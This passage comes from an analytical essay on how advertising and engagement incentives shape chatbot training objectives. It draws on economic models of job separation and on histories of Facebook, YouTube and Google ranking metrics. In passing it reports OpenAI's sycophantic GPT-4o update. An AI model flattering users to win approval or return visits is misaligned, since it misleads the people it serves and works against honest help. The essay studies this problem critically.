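One of the three alternatives Hitzig proposed is a cross-subsidy, in which businesses that use AI for valuable work pay a surcharge to fund free access for everyone else. American telephone companies similarly pay into a fund that keeps service affordable in rural areas. A cross-subsidy would remove advertisers, but it would give businesses a reason to switch to a rival that didn't charge extra.

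Another option is to accept advertising under binding, independent oversight of how the company uses personal data. She cited German law, which gives workers up to half the seats on large companies' supervisory boards, and Meta's Oversight Board, whose rulings on individual posts the company must follow. As she described it, this oversight would cover data, but to protect the training objective it would also have to cover reward signals and launch decisions.

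Her last proposal would put users' data under the control of a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to its members, like MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative whose members decide who may study their health records. Thumbs-up clicks and return visits are also users' data, so a trust could refuse to let a company use them as reward signals in training. The trust would need considerable technical skill to know when to refuse.

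OpenAI's general defence is that it ranks its priorities. Communicate Online's *As ads come to AI chatbots, OpenAI faces test of trust* reports that the company's advertising leadership says user trust comes first, followed by user value, advertiser value and revenue. Simo's January post adds the commercial argument that OpenAI's long-term business depends on products people value enough to pay for. This argument has force because advertising brings in less than a dollar per user. But it applies only to bias that users can detect, since people don't cancel subscriptions over bias they haven't noticed. Ranking priorities also leaves Hitzig's main question open, because OpenAI sets and applies the ranking and can change it.

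### Anthropic's alternative

Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would keep Claude free of advertising. It argued that even ads shown separately from the answers would give it a reason to optimise for how long people stay and how often they return. It then made the point in Super Bowl commercials. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* reports that the research firm Meltwater found a warmer response to these commercials than to OpenAI's. Forrester's own panel was less troubled by the idea of ads, and most members would accept them in exchange for free access.

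Altman called the commercials dishonest and said Anthropic sells an expensive product to rich people, while OpenAI wants to reach those who can't pay. Claude also has a free plan, but Altman's point about access has some theoretical support. Ji and colleagues modelled a single company that chooses its chatbot's quality, prices and amount of advertising. They found that ads can pay for useful service to people who would get none if the company sold only subscriptions. But users on the middle and ad-free plans can lose, because worse middle plans let the company charge more for the best one. A moderate cap on advertising can leave consumers better off overall than either a ban or no limit. The model covers only the service's capability and how much advertising degrades it, so we can learn little from it about flattery.

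Giving up advertising removes one reason for a company to keep people talking, since a subscriber who sends twice as many messages pays the same fee and costs more to serve. But the company still earns more when subscribers stay longer. If a plan costs p a month and a fraction c of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber pays p/c in total. At $20 a month, cutting monthly cancellations from 5% to 4% raises that total from $400 to $500. A company can reduce cancellations by making its model more useful or by making people feel attached to it.

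Anyone can check Anthropic's promise by seeing whether Claude shows ads, but the promise does not cover what the company rewards in training. OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update when ChatGPT made its money from subscriptions, nine months before the company announced any advertising.

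## Why would it matter who sets the objective?

Even a company that wants an honest chatbot has to get its employees to build one, and it can measure some of their work much better than the rest. It can easily count daily users, but it has no equally good measure of whether the model told people things they needed to hear. Economists have long studied this kind of problem with models, and have found reasons both for separating the people who set a training objective from the people who sell the product and for keeping them together.

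### Jobs with several tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute about paying teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder. Critics expect teachers to drill the basic skills being tested and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. Both sides could be right, because pay for one task affects both how hard people work and what they work on.

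Take a manager at a chatbot company who puts effort t₁ into growth and t₂ into the quality of the model. The company can measure growth and pays her for it at rate a. It can't measure quality, but she cares about quality as if someone paid her for it at rate b = 1. Her effort costs her

C = (t₁² + t₂²)/2 + 0.5t₁t₂

The last term makes the two tasks compete, since the more she does of one, the more tiring an extra hour on the other becomes. She works on each task until a little more effort would cost her as much as it brings in:

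a = t₁ + 0.5t₂ and 1 = t₂ + 0.5t₁

Solving these gives t₁ = (a − 0.5)/0.75 and t₂ = (1 − 0.5a)/0.75. At a = 1 she puts 0.67 into each task. At a = 1.5 she puts 1.33 into growth and only 0.33 into quality, and at a = 2 she puts nothing into quality. She cares about quality as much as before, but the higher reward for growth draws her effort away from it.

The company's simplest remedy is to pay less for growth. Suppose a unit of effort is worth B₁ to the company when it goes into growth and B₂ when it goes into quality. If we ignore errors in measuring growth, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula gives the best rate for this manager as a = B₁ − 0.5B₂. With B₁ = 2, the best rate is 1.5 if quality is worth 1, and 1 if quality is worth 2. If quality is worth 3, the rate falls to 0.5, and she stops working on growth altogether. A flat salary can be the best contract even when the employer has a good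 measure of one task. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why homeowners seldom offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and unpleasant. A builder in a hurry can skimp on care that the homeowner doesn't know how to specify.

The other remedy is to split the job. Someone who does only the quality task supplies t₂ = 1, however much the company pays its growth staff. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer who can divide many small tasks between two equally able people should give one the tasks that are easy to measure and the other those that are hard to measure. The first should get stronger performance pay than the second, and they should not share responsibility for any task.

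Two specialists cost more than one manager, though, so a fair comparison has two people on each side.

| Pay rate for growth | Two generalists: growth | Two generalists: quality | Two specialists: growth | Two specialists: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 2.67 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The generalists together supply more quality than the specialist as long as the rate for growth, a, is below 1.25. In this example, then, splitting the job yields more quality only when growth incentives are strong, and a company that could weaken them might not need to split it. Weakening them may be difficult in practice, because a includes promotions, shares and the chief executive's attention as well as bonuses.

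Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that employers can't always separate output from quality, and reward weights are a difficult case of this. A single number determines how far training favours user approval over accuracy, so a company can't assign part of it to the growth specialist and can only choose who sets it. Their model implies that the company should choose someone with no stake in growth, but in the example such a person puts no effort into growth, even where it would mean that more people got useful help.

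Flat pay also leaves open what the objective-setting team will work for. Tirole's *The Internal Organization of Government* (1993) considers civil servants, whose pay depends little on results for much the same reasons. Their careers then become a large part of their motivation, and they pursue whatever mission will earn them a promotion or their next job, which may not be the mission the public would choose. Researchers who set reward weights might similarly pursue a high place on a public leaderboard.

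### Advocates for opposing causes

Much of the work behind a training objective is gathering information, and a different argument for separation applies to that work. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why an organisation might want people who argue for only one side, as lawyers do in court. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) gives a compact version of this model that fits a decision about a reward weight quite well.

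Suppose a company must decide whether to raise the weight on user approval, lower it or leave it alone. There may be evidence for raising it and, independently, evidence for lowering it. Searching for either kind takes effort K and succeeds with probability 0.4. The company moves the weight if it gets evidence on only one side. It can't verify how hard anyone searched, so it must tie rewards to the decision.

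If one analyst does both searches and earns a reward whenever the weight changes, her first search gives her a 40% chance of the reward, and the second raises it only to 48% (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), because evidence for one side may cancel what she has found for the other. The reward must therefore be at least K/0.08, or 12.5K, for the second search to be worth doing. At that reward, the company pays her 6K on average for work that costs her 2K. If each search succeeded half the time or more, no reward tied to the decision would get her to do both.

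Suppose the company hires two advocates and rewards one only if the weight goes up and the other only if it goes down. Each wins when she finds evidence and her opponent doesn't, which happens 24% of the time. A reward of K/0.24, or about 4.2K, is enough to keep her searching and costs the company K per advocate on average. A later extension, *Partisan Advocates*, finds that advocates who already favour one side are cheaper to hire than impartial ones. On this view, a product team that loves engagement data and a research team that distrusts it are both useful, as long as neither has to make the other's case.

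The argument depends on two conditions that an AI company may not meet. In Beniers and colleagues' version, advocates can't forge or hide evidence, but a product team that runs the A/B tests could leave out an inconvenient result. The decision maker must also belong to neither side, so the model supports having two teams that argue opposite sides, with neither controlling the objective. In most AI companies, the decision would pass to the chief executive, who also answers for revenue.

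Beniers and colleagues add that advocates often take turns. In many European governments, spending ministries first argue for larger budgets, and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. Taking turns costs the employer less, because it can adjust the second advocate's reward to what the first one found. But decisions take longer or, if time is short, each advocate investigates less thoroughly.

Tirole describes another way to use people with clashing aims, which is to shift control from one to the other. A public enterprise normally deals with a sympathetic spending ministry, but if it runs a large deficit, the stricter finance ministry takes over. The threat encourages the enterprise to behave well. An AI company could copy this by letting a product-minded team set the reward weights until the model's score on a sycophancy test crossed a fixed limit, after which a stricter team would set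 them.

### Independence over goals and over instruments

Central banks are the best-known example of insulating decisions from people with short-term goals. Politicians facing an election may want cheap credit now and leave the inflation for later, so many countries have taken control of interest rates away from them. In 1994 Debelle and Fischer, in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be*, distinguished two kinds of independence. A bank with goal independence decides what monetary policy is for, such as whether stable prices matter more than stable output, while a bank with instrument independence decides only how to reach a goal that someone else has set. New Zealand's central bank had only instrument independence, because its governor had a contract with the government that specified the inflation target.

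Debelle and Fischer argue that central banks should have instrument independence but not goal independence. In their view, elected governments should choose between inflation and recession, and any institution performs worse if it doesn't have to account for its actions. An insulated bank may also pursue its own goal too hard. Germany's Bundesbank was among the most independent central banks, yet in the recession of the early 1980s Germany lost 3.6% of a year's output for each percentage point by which inflation fell, compared with 1.8% in the United States. A team that sets AI training objectives could likewise try so hard to prevent flattery that its model contradicts people for no good reason.

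Their statistical evidence for the distinction is thin. Across 17 industrialised countries, inflation tended to be lower where the law named price stability as a goal and where the central bank controlled its own instruments, while the rules for appointing its leaders made no clear difference. But when a regression includes both of the first two factors, each estimate is less than two standard errors from zero. Countries that dislike inflation may also tend to create independent banks, so the dislike could explain both the independence and the low inflation.

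At an AI company, goal independence would let the objective-setting team write the model specification. With only instrument independence, the team would choose reward signals and weights to meet a specification that others had approved. Instrument independence addresses the objection that nobody elected the researchers, but it's harder to run at an AI company than at a central bank. An inflation target can be checked against published statistics, while "optimise for the user's benefit" leaves open how much the user's approval should count, so whoever sets that weight also settles part of the goal. Executives could instead give the team a sycophancy rate to hit, but then the multitask problem would return, because the team would have a reason to neglect any fault that the test missed.

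### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A superior who knows little about a proposal usually approves it, because choosing for herself would more likely make things worse. The subordinate who wrote the proposal then has real authority, even though the superior has formal authority.

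Suppose an objective-setting team has the final say over reward weights and learns enough to judge the options for itself 20% of the time. The product team, which runs the user tests, knows enough 90% of the time. The objective-setting team makes its own choice in 20% of cases and approves the product team's recommendation in another 72% (0.8 × 0.9). In the remaining 8%, neither team knows enough to propose a change. If the product team had the final say, it would make its own choice in 90% of cases. Who has the final say therefore affects at most 18% of decisions (0.2 × 0.9), those where both teams know enough to judge the options.

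The objective-setting team could gain more control by running its own tests. If it were well informed 60% of the time, its formal right could affect 54% of decisions. But the product team would then have less reason to investigate. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate gains from finding its favourite option only when the superior doesn't overrule it. If the superior is well informed 60% of the time instead of 20%, the subordinate can expect to gain half as much from searching.

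A team also loses real authority when it is overloaded or in a hurry. If a product will soon be obsolete, each week of checking uses up a larger share of its useful life, and Aghion and Tirole show that the superior then checks less. OpenAI's faster release schedule would therefore make formal authority over any one model less valuable.

The model assumes that approving a proposal blindly is better, on average, than doing nothing. But a company that already has a good chatbot can keep it, so an uninformed team could refuse every update it didn't understand. The team would then have real power, but it would block good updates along with bad ones.

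### The case for keeping the jobs together

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model can also support integration. The manager neglected quality because her two tasks competed for effort, but some tasks make each other easier. Someone who reads complaints to find out why subscribers leave also learns where the AI gives bad answers. If the term 0.5t₁t₂ in the cost of effort becomes −0.5t₁t₂, her effort on quality becomes (1 + 0.5a)/0.75. At a = 1 that is 2, twice what the specialist supplies. Paying her more for growth raises it further. Whether to split the job therefore depends heavily on whether work on growth helps or hinders work on quality. Both seem likely at an AI company, because learning about users helps with both tasks, while choosing a reward weight means trading one against the other.

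Separation can also reduce how much the objective-setting team learns about users. Aghion and Tirole find that a subordinate whose aims differ sharply from the superior's may withhold information, because a better-informed superior is more likely to overrule it. In their basic model, an independent team has no such reason to withhold information. A product team that lost control of the objective might therefore share less of what it knows about users, even though the objective-setting team would now depend on that knowledge. When the two sides want nearly the same thing, having a formal superior can instead encourage communication, but separation then has less to offer.

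Separating control may also make mistakes last longer. Users' exposure to bad models depends on how many a company releases and how long each stays in use. If a separate team halved the number of bad releases but took twice as long to fix each one, total exposure would be unchanged. A handover between departments could easily have added a few days to the time OpenAI took to withdraw its GPT-4o update.

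The objective-setting team and the revenue-driven units share a superior who can overrule both, unless they have different owners. Defenders of integration can reasonably ask what the extra department is for. If the chief executive wants a good model, she can tell her managers so and pay them accordingly. If she wants growth above all, she can overrule the objective-setting team or replace its head. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument for splitting jobs doesn't help with the second case, because they assume an employer who values quality and can't get it.

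A superior can, however, make it harder for herself to overrule subordinates. Debelle and Fischer cite a model by Lohmann in which a government may override its central bank but incurs a penalty for doing so. The bank then behaves independently in ordinary times and responds more strongly to large shocks, and the government never has to step in. A chief executive who had to publish her reasons for overruling a reward weight would face a similar penalty. Aghion and Tirole write that a superior who expects to need her subordinates' initiative for years can also build a reputation for intervening only in important matters. Neither device would restrain a chief executive who thought the company's survival was at stake.

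### Predictions for other industries

Other industries have tried the arrangements these theories disagree about. Firms that chose separation may have been unusual to begin with, so cases in which a regulator forced the change should be more informative.

- **Pay.** If strong incentives cause the damage, weakening them should improve quality even where nobody changes department. Separation should then add little among professionals on flat salaries.
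- **Visibility.** Separation should do most good where customers can't judge what they are getting.
- **Information.** Independent units that collect their own evidence should overrule the business more often than units that rely on its reports. If both kinds overrule equally often, Aghion and Tirole's account is missing something.
- **Costs.** Separated firms should make slower decisions and pass less information between departments. If they don't, much of the case for integration fails.
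- **Pressure.** Separation under a common owner should hold while little money is at stake and weaken when a great deal is. A unit with different owners should hold up better.

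## What happened to ranking objectives at Facebook, YouTube and Google?

Companies running social media feeds and search engines faced the conflict between usage and quality years before chatbot companies did, and leaks and lawsuits have made public much of what their managers wrote about it. Facebook's chief executive personally decided how far the company could depart from its main engagement metric. At YouTube, engineers chose the metric and executives turned it into a target. Google had long shielded its search engineers from concerns about advertising revenue, but a weak quarter in 2019 strained that arrangement.

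### Facebook's points for interaction

During 2017, Facebook's users were commenting, liking and sharing less. CNN Business' *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* reports that in December the company quickly drew up a plan to rank posts by a new metric, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). Facebook launched it early in 2018. The Wall Street Journal (2021) obtained internal documents and reported how many points each kind of interaction earned.

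| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or a reshare without added text | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, or a reshare with added text | 30 |

Facebook multiplied the points according to how close the two people were. Its software predicted how likely a user was to interact with a post in each of these ways, so the score was a weighted sum, much like a chatbot's reward.

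To research the weights, Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction, and Facebook used the results to adjust how much each relationship counted.

Mark Zuckerberg announced the change in January 2018 as a way to improve people's wellbeing, and warned that they would probably spend less time on Facebook. He told investors that month that showing fewer viral videos had already cut use by about 50 million hours a day. So the chief executive was willing to give up one engagement metric, but he replaced it with another that had been falling.

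The new score rewarded arguments as much as friendly conversations. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the success of a post listing things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying". It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If every comment counted as significant, the comments alone were worth as much as 480,000 likes. Peretti was not a neutral observer, because BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for readers, but Facebook's own researchers heard similar complaints. A political party in Poland told them that the change had led it to shift from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative.

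The emoji reactions drew the most criticism. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* reported that Facebook had counted each one, including the angry face, as five likes since 2017. According to Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook reasoned that a post had made a greater emotional impression if someone bothered to choose an emoji. The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* quotes an employee who warned that this could favour controversial posts over agreeable ones and let in more spam and clickbait. A 2019 analysis by the firm NewsWhip found that MSI had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns, and that angry reactions dominated many pages.

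Some critics thought the Post overemphasized anger. Facebook gave all five emoji the same weight, and the Cato Institute points out that people used "Love" 25 to 30 times as often as "Angry", so Love added far more points across the site. But a feed ranks posts against each other, so a rare reaction can still greatly affect the ranking of the few posts that attract it. At one point per like and five per emoji, an insulting post with 300 likes and 200 angry faces scores 1,300 points and ranks above a family photograph with 1,000 likes.

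Facebook cut the ranking weight of the angry reaction to zero in September 2020. Engagement did not change, according to *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a blog post about the Washington Post's findings. If that is right, Facebook could have made the change years earlier at no commercial cost, so its interest in revenue can't by itself explain the delay.

The change also kept the larger weight on comments. If the insulting post drew 100 significant comments and the photograph drew 10, the insulting post would still score higher, 3,300 points to 1,300, even with angry reactions worth zero points.

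Drew Pusateri, a Facebook spokesman, said the company had tested several versions of the system and done significant research before launch, according to a report reproduced by Canal Meio. Another spokesman correctly told the Journal that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Employees had raised a narrower complaint, that the formula rewarded divisive posts over other posts on the site.

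### What Facebook's integrity staff could change

Facebook's integrity teams worked on misinformation, hate speech and similar problems. In 2018 the company moved them into a central group with growth and advertising, under Javier Olivan, who had led growth for years. Integrity staff could run experiments on the feed and propose changes, but they needed approval from people who tracked how each change affected usage.

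One proposal concerned predicted reshares. When Facebook's software scored a post for a user, it added points for the interactions the post would probably get from other people if that user reshared it. Integrity researchers found that this bonus helped false and divisive material spread. In spring 2020, Facebook removed the bonus for civic and health topics.

Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, brought Zuckerberg the idea of a wider change. The Wall Street Journal reported that she later told colleagues he didn't think the company could apply it broadly, and that Facebook wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

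Zuckerberg had approved the MSI objective, heard the objection to it and made the decision. He used MSI to judge a proposal based on the claim that MSI rewarded the wrong things. Removing heated arguments from the feed would almost inevitably lower the score.

The New York Times described a second case in November 2020. Facebook had asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, and found that widely seen posts were more likely to be rated bad. Engineers trained a model to predict these answers and used it to move the worst-rated posts down the feed. People saw less objectionable material, but they also opened Facebook less often, which reduced sessions, a metric that executives watched closely.

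The team called the results good except for the fall in sessions, which "motivated us to try a different approach". It then tested a weaker demotion of such posts. This version left more of them in view, the number of sessions held steady, and Facebook approved it.

No executive had to reject the stronger version, because the team had already stopped pursuing it. A team that did not have to worry about sessions might have shown Zuckerberg both versions, explained the benefits and drawbacks of each, and made him choose. He might have had a respectable reason for choosing the weaker one, since people who open an app less often may be missing something they value, but he would have had to weigh that against the harm.

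Civic Integrity, which dealt with elections and political harms, came closest of Facebook's teams to having its own mission. Time magazine reported in 2021 that the team's members had pledged to put the public's interests ahead of Facebook's. In December 2020, a month after the US presidential election, Facebook broke up the team and moved its staff into other groups.

Frances Haugen, who was a product manager on the team and later leaked thousands of internal documents, said this was when she stopped trusting Facebook to invest what was needed to keep people safe. Guy Rosen, the head of integrity, replied that the company had not abandoned the work but had merged the team into a larger one so that methods developed for elections could be used elsewhere.

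OpenAI's leaders made a similar argument in 2026 when they moved safety staff into research. The argument has some merit, because a specialist team can't improve products it never works on. But the Facebook team's mission had depended on its members' pledge and its managers' tolerance. Facebook could end the arrangement with an internal reorganisation, without needing anyone outside the company to agree.

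### YouTube's billion hours

YouTube adopted watch time partly to improve quality. Until 2012 its main metric was views, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails even if people left within seconds. Cristos Goodrow, an engineer, argued that people who watched for longer were more satisfied, and that their satisfaction would bring in more advertising and more video makers. He took six months to win the argument, according to *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*, an essay that draws on John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters* (2018). The new recommendation system launched in March 2012. Goodrow later wrote that views immediately fell by 20%, and YouTube accepted the loss.

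In Doerr's book, Goodrow gives the example of someone who wants to learn to tie a bow tie. One video explains it clearly in a minute. Another lasts ten minutes and is full of jokes, but the viewer may not be able to tie one by the end. Goodrow's colleagues in Google search would have ranked the short video first. He wanted YouTube to favour the long one, because he thought people came to YouTube to enjoy themselves.

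This view is reasonable for entertainment but poor for medical advice or news, and YouTube applied it to all three by using a single metric for the whole site.

In autumn 2012 YouTube's chief executive, Salar Kamangar, and his deputies set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. Efrati's *YouTube Revenue Lags Forecasts as Competition Mounts* describes this as a tenfold increase, to about a fifth of the time people spent watching television. Bergen's *YouTube Executives Ignored Warnings, Letting Toxic Videos Run Rampant* (2019) reports that Susan Wojcicki, who replaced Kamangar in 2014, supported the target and said it gave technical staff "a North Star". YouTube reached it in October 2016.

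YouTube used such metrics to decide how to pay staff and to build its recommendation software, according to Fortune (2019). Holmstrom and Milgrom warn about this kind of strong incentive on a measurable task, and at YouTube the people subject to it also designed the ranking.

The Week's *YouTube ignored warnings about toxic content as it pursued higher engagement* summarises Bergen's interviews with more than 20 current and former employees. Scores of people had raised concerns about false and inflammatory videos, and for some time the basic reply was "Don't rock the boat." One engineer proposed that YouTube keep videos that came close to breaking the rules but stop recommending them. YouTube rejected the idea in 2016 and adopted a similar policy in January 2019, according to a Verge report on Bergen's investigation.

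YouTube answered that "generally extreme content does not perform well on the platform". Gizmodo's *YouTube Says ‘Extreme’ Videos Don’t Do Well* treats this claim with some disbelief. The claim could be true on average even if some extreme videos did very well with a small audience. But if extreme content did poorly, YouTube could have accepted the engineer's proposal in 2016 without losing much watch time.

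Executives did sometimes put quality ahead of the watch-time target. In Doerr's book, Goodrow describes a decision to stop recommending trashy, tabloid-style videos, which slightly reduced watch time. Still, the target meant that anyone who proposed a change had to explain the lost hours, while people who defended the existing system did not have to answer for an equally prominent measure of the harm it caused.

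YouTube has since tried to measure satisfaction more directly. Goodrow wrote in a 2021 company blog post that YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts their viewing as "valued watch time" only if they give it four or five. Most people never answer, so YouTube trains a model to predict the ratings they would have given.

Predicting viewers' survey ratings addresses one fault in watch time, which is that people finish videos they regret watching. But the model still has to infer most viewers' opinions from the minority who answer surveys, and YouTube has not published how much weight it gives the predicted ratings relative to watch time. Viewers can also be satisfied with a video because it confirms something false.

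### Do people want what engagement ranking shows them?

Companies often defend engagement metrics by arguing that people engage with what they like. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this claim on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, published in PNAS Nexus in 2025. They registered their plan in advance and recruited 806 users in February 2023. For each user, they collected about ten tweets from the top of Twitter's ranked feed and about ten from a feed that showed the newest tweets first. The users then answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see others like it.

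Among the political tweets that Twitter's ranking selected, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% attacked the other political side, compared with 38%. Users said these tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents. They slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but not the political ones.

The defence of engagement is therefore fairly sound for the feed as a whole but fails for political tweets. A company that looked only at average satisfaction could miss the problem, because most tweets are not political.

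Milli and colleagues then reordered the same tweets by what users said they wanted. This reduced anger, partisanship and hostility, but it may also have shown users more material that agreed with their existing views. Stated preferences therefore have their own bias, which resembles sycophancy. A chatbot company that replaced return rates with user ratings could reduce the problems caused by optimizing for return rates but make sycophancy worse.

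The study covers only Twitter, over a few weeks soon after Elon Musk bought it, and can't show how users would have felt after months with a different feed. It also didn't examine ranking at Facebook or YouTube. But it compares two feeds for the same people, so it is better evidence about the effect of engagement ranking than complaints from publishers or staff.

### Google's wall between search and advertising

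Google has never sold positions in its unpaid search results. Its *Our Honest Results Policy* promises that advertisers get no ranking boost, and OpenAI has made a very similar promise about ads in ChatGPT.

Ben Gomes, who ran search from 2018 to 2020, described the limits of this division when he testified in *United States v. Google* in October 2023. The Justice Department had accused the company of illegally maintaining a monopoly in search. A government lawyer asked Gomes whether Google generally tried to keep search separate from advertising, and he replied "No," according to the transcript published by The Capitol Forum (2023). He explained that the division meant no amount of spending on ads could affect a site's unpaid ranking. Otherwise, he said, both sides were building a single page together, and it had to look coherent.

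In practice the division went a little further than the policy, because Google tried not to burden search engineers with revenue concerns. Gomes testified that revenue had not been part of his job as an engineer, though he became more aware of it after his promotion. This practice was a separate protection, since Google could keep advertisers out of the ranking and still judge search managers by how much their product earned.

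### The 2019 code yellow

On 1 February 2019, Google's finance staff asked the search team for a few million more daily users in the United States and Germany, to align its targets with the company's revenue plan. The emails that followed between Gomes, Fox and Thakur (2019) later became evidence in the trial. Shashi Thakur, who led much of search engineering, objected that he had nothing he could adjust to produce a given number of users. "There was a good reason our founders separated search from ads," he wrote, and asked whether they could raise this with Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive.

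Nick Fox, the head of product for search, compared Google to a factory in which the ads team controlled the price of each widget and the search team controlled the quantity. The ads team worked hard to raise the price and felt that search wasn't doing enough to raise the quantity. Fox thought search's approach had served Google well. He observed that the advertising approach produced strong revenue growth but also two and a half screens of ads on a phone.

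Four days after the finance request, advertising executives declared a "code yellow", an internal alarm, over search revenue (Fisher and Dischler, 2019). Jerry Dischler, one of the executives, wrote in an email that searches were growing more slowly than forecast, and asked the search and Chrome browser teams to investigate. He told recipients not to share the message widely, because it contained confidential financial information and because Google prided itself on not asking its teams to worry about revenue.

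Google's information barrier protected the engineers but not their managers, who knew how much money the company needed and could pass the pressure down as a goal for more searches without mentioning money. A draft goal for 2019 was to raise commercial searches by 2%. Thakur reported that Google removed the figure from its published company goals because one executive feared a leak would create expectations among investors.

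Gomes replied on 6 February. He agreed with Thakur that search was "getting too close to the money", and thought his team should help investigate a loss of searches but not a loss of revenue. Fox was more resigned. He wrote that search was the company's revenue engine and revenue was weak, so these requests were probably the new reality of their jobs.

The alarm ended after seven weeks, when Google met its targets. Prabhakar Raghavan, then head of advertising, credited engineers who had raised revenue per thousand searches. But he told Gomes that the company would badly miss its plan for the year without "drastic steps on the query side".

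Gomes drafted an irritated answer that he later said he never sent. He wrote that search could easily get more queries in ways that would hurt users, for instance by turning off spelling correction so that people had to search again. He also argued that query count would be a bad launch metric even if everyone agreed not to do such things. Each proposed change would have to pass a test that favoured slightly less efficient searching, and the effect could build up over many changes, as it can when selecting among candidate models.

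The two sides eventually settled on another metric, the semantic user need, or SUN. It counts similar searches made in one visit as a single need, such as "costume" followed by "Halloween costume". Suppose people bring Google 100 needs and make 150 searches. An improvement then cuts the average from 1.5 searches per need to 1.2, and people start bringing 105 needs. Searches fall by 16%, to 126, while the number of needs served rises by 5%. Managers would reject this improvement if they were judged on searches but launch it if they were judged on needs.

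Gomes's search team knew enough to explain what was wrong with the ads team's preferred metric and had enough standing to get it changed. But the new metric still measured growth, and the financial pressure soon returned.

By late April, advertising executives wanted Chrome to undo a change to its address bar that had been live for seven months and had reduced searches. Anil Sabharwal, who ran Chrome, wrote that everyone agreed the reversal would be worse for users. He offered other changes that he thought would both increase searches and be good for users. Fox doubted that the address bar mattered much to people's experience of Chrome and thought the revenue at stake was large. But he worried about forcing the reversal on Sabharwal's team. The exchange is in Dischler (2019).

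On 3 May, Dischler asked the others to reconsider. He said the sales staff were about to miss their quota for a second quarter, and that another fall in the share price would hurt the morale of everyone trying to live in an expensive area. He added that he was proud of Google's "pure approach" and did not want teams to think they were acting because the advertising team needed money. He also said the search team was helping to speed up a new mobile layout that would raise revenue. The published exchange ends with his request, so it does not show whether Chrome reversed the change.

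Dischler's remark about the share price shows why the telecoms rules on pay matter. Employees in search and Chrome owned Google shares, so a poor quarter for advertising affected them too. Even if they had worked in a separate department and refused to look at revenue data, they would still have had a personal reason to help the advertising business.

### What the emails prove

Google maintains that its ad systems do not affect unpaid search results, and a spokesman said so when the emails came out, according to The Star's *Google’s 2019 ‘Code Yellow’ blurred line between search, ads* (2023). Danny Sullivan, who speaks for the search team, had gone further in April 2019, telling users that search was "completely separate from ads" (Search Engine Roundtable, 2019). He was explaining that Google uses no advertising signals to rank results, and nothing in the emails contradicts this. But ten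 days later, Chrome, search and advertising executives were discussing which product changes could bring in more searches before the end of the quarter.

*In Response To Google*, by the technology critic Zitron, argues that advertising executives pushed the search team around. Zitron also suggests that Google weakened its defences against poor-quality sites in March 2019, during the revenue dispute. He cites an analysis by the firm Sistrix that found that three quarters of the sites that gained from that month's ranking update had lost ground in earlier ones. Google called the suggestion baseless speculation and said that the update, like all its others, was meant to improve results.

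The first half of Zitron's case is much stronger than the second. The emails show repeated pressure from advertising executives, and Gomes plainly resented it. The Sistrix figure shows that some sites recovered, but that could also happen if Google was correcting an earlier mistake. Neither the emails nor the figure connects the update to revenue.

Gomes later testified that he had written the first email at six in the morning in a moment of frustration over how to set a shared goal, and that search and advertising both wanted to keep users for the long run. Google had called him as a witness in its defence, so he had reason to play the conflict down. But people exaggerate in annoyed emails, and his testimony that he objected mainly to the metric fits the rest of the exchange.

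Gomes left search in 2020 to work on education products, and Raghavan took over search as well as advertising. No public evidence shows that Pichai moved Gomes because of the dispute. The change still mattered because it put one executive in charge of both. Before it, Gomes and Raghavan had reported to Pichai as equals, so either could refuse the other and leave Pichai to settle the disagreement. In October 2024 Raghavan became Google's chief technologist, and Fox took over the combined job.

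Google's experience fits the prediction that separation under a common owner will weaken when a lot of money is at stake. The rule that advertisers can't buy rankings appears to have survived. But even though Google was one of the most profitable companies in the world, a poor start to one quarter put pressure on the weaker custom of keeping search managers away from revenue targets.

### When the chief executive owns the metric

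Trials over social media's effects on young people have produced more evidence about who set Facebook's and Instagram's goals. Zuckerberg testified in Los Angeles in February 2026. Reuters reported that a lawyer showed him emails from 2014 and 2015 in which he had set goals of raising the time people spent by double-digit percentages. Zuckerberg said Meta used to have such goals but had since changed its approach.

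California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in Oakland that August, accusing it of misleading the public about the risks to children (Revell, 2026, *Meta heads to trial over alleged social media addiction, risks to children*). Jurors heard about one document that called young users "the best ones" and another that described teenagers as "hooked" (The Irish Times, 2026, *US states accuse Meta of hiding research on teen social media addiction*). Lawyers choose such phrases because they sound bad, and they don't show how Meta ranked posts. The chief executive's own targets are better evidence because they show that the pressure to increase the time users spent came from the top of the company.

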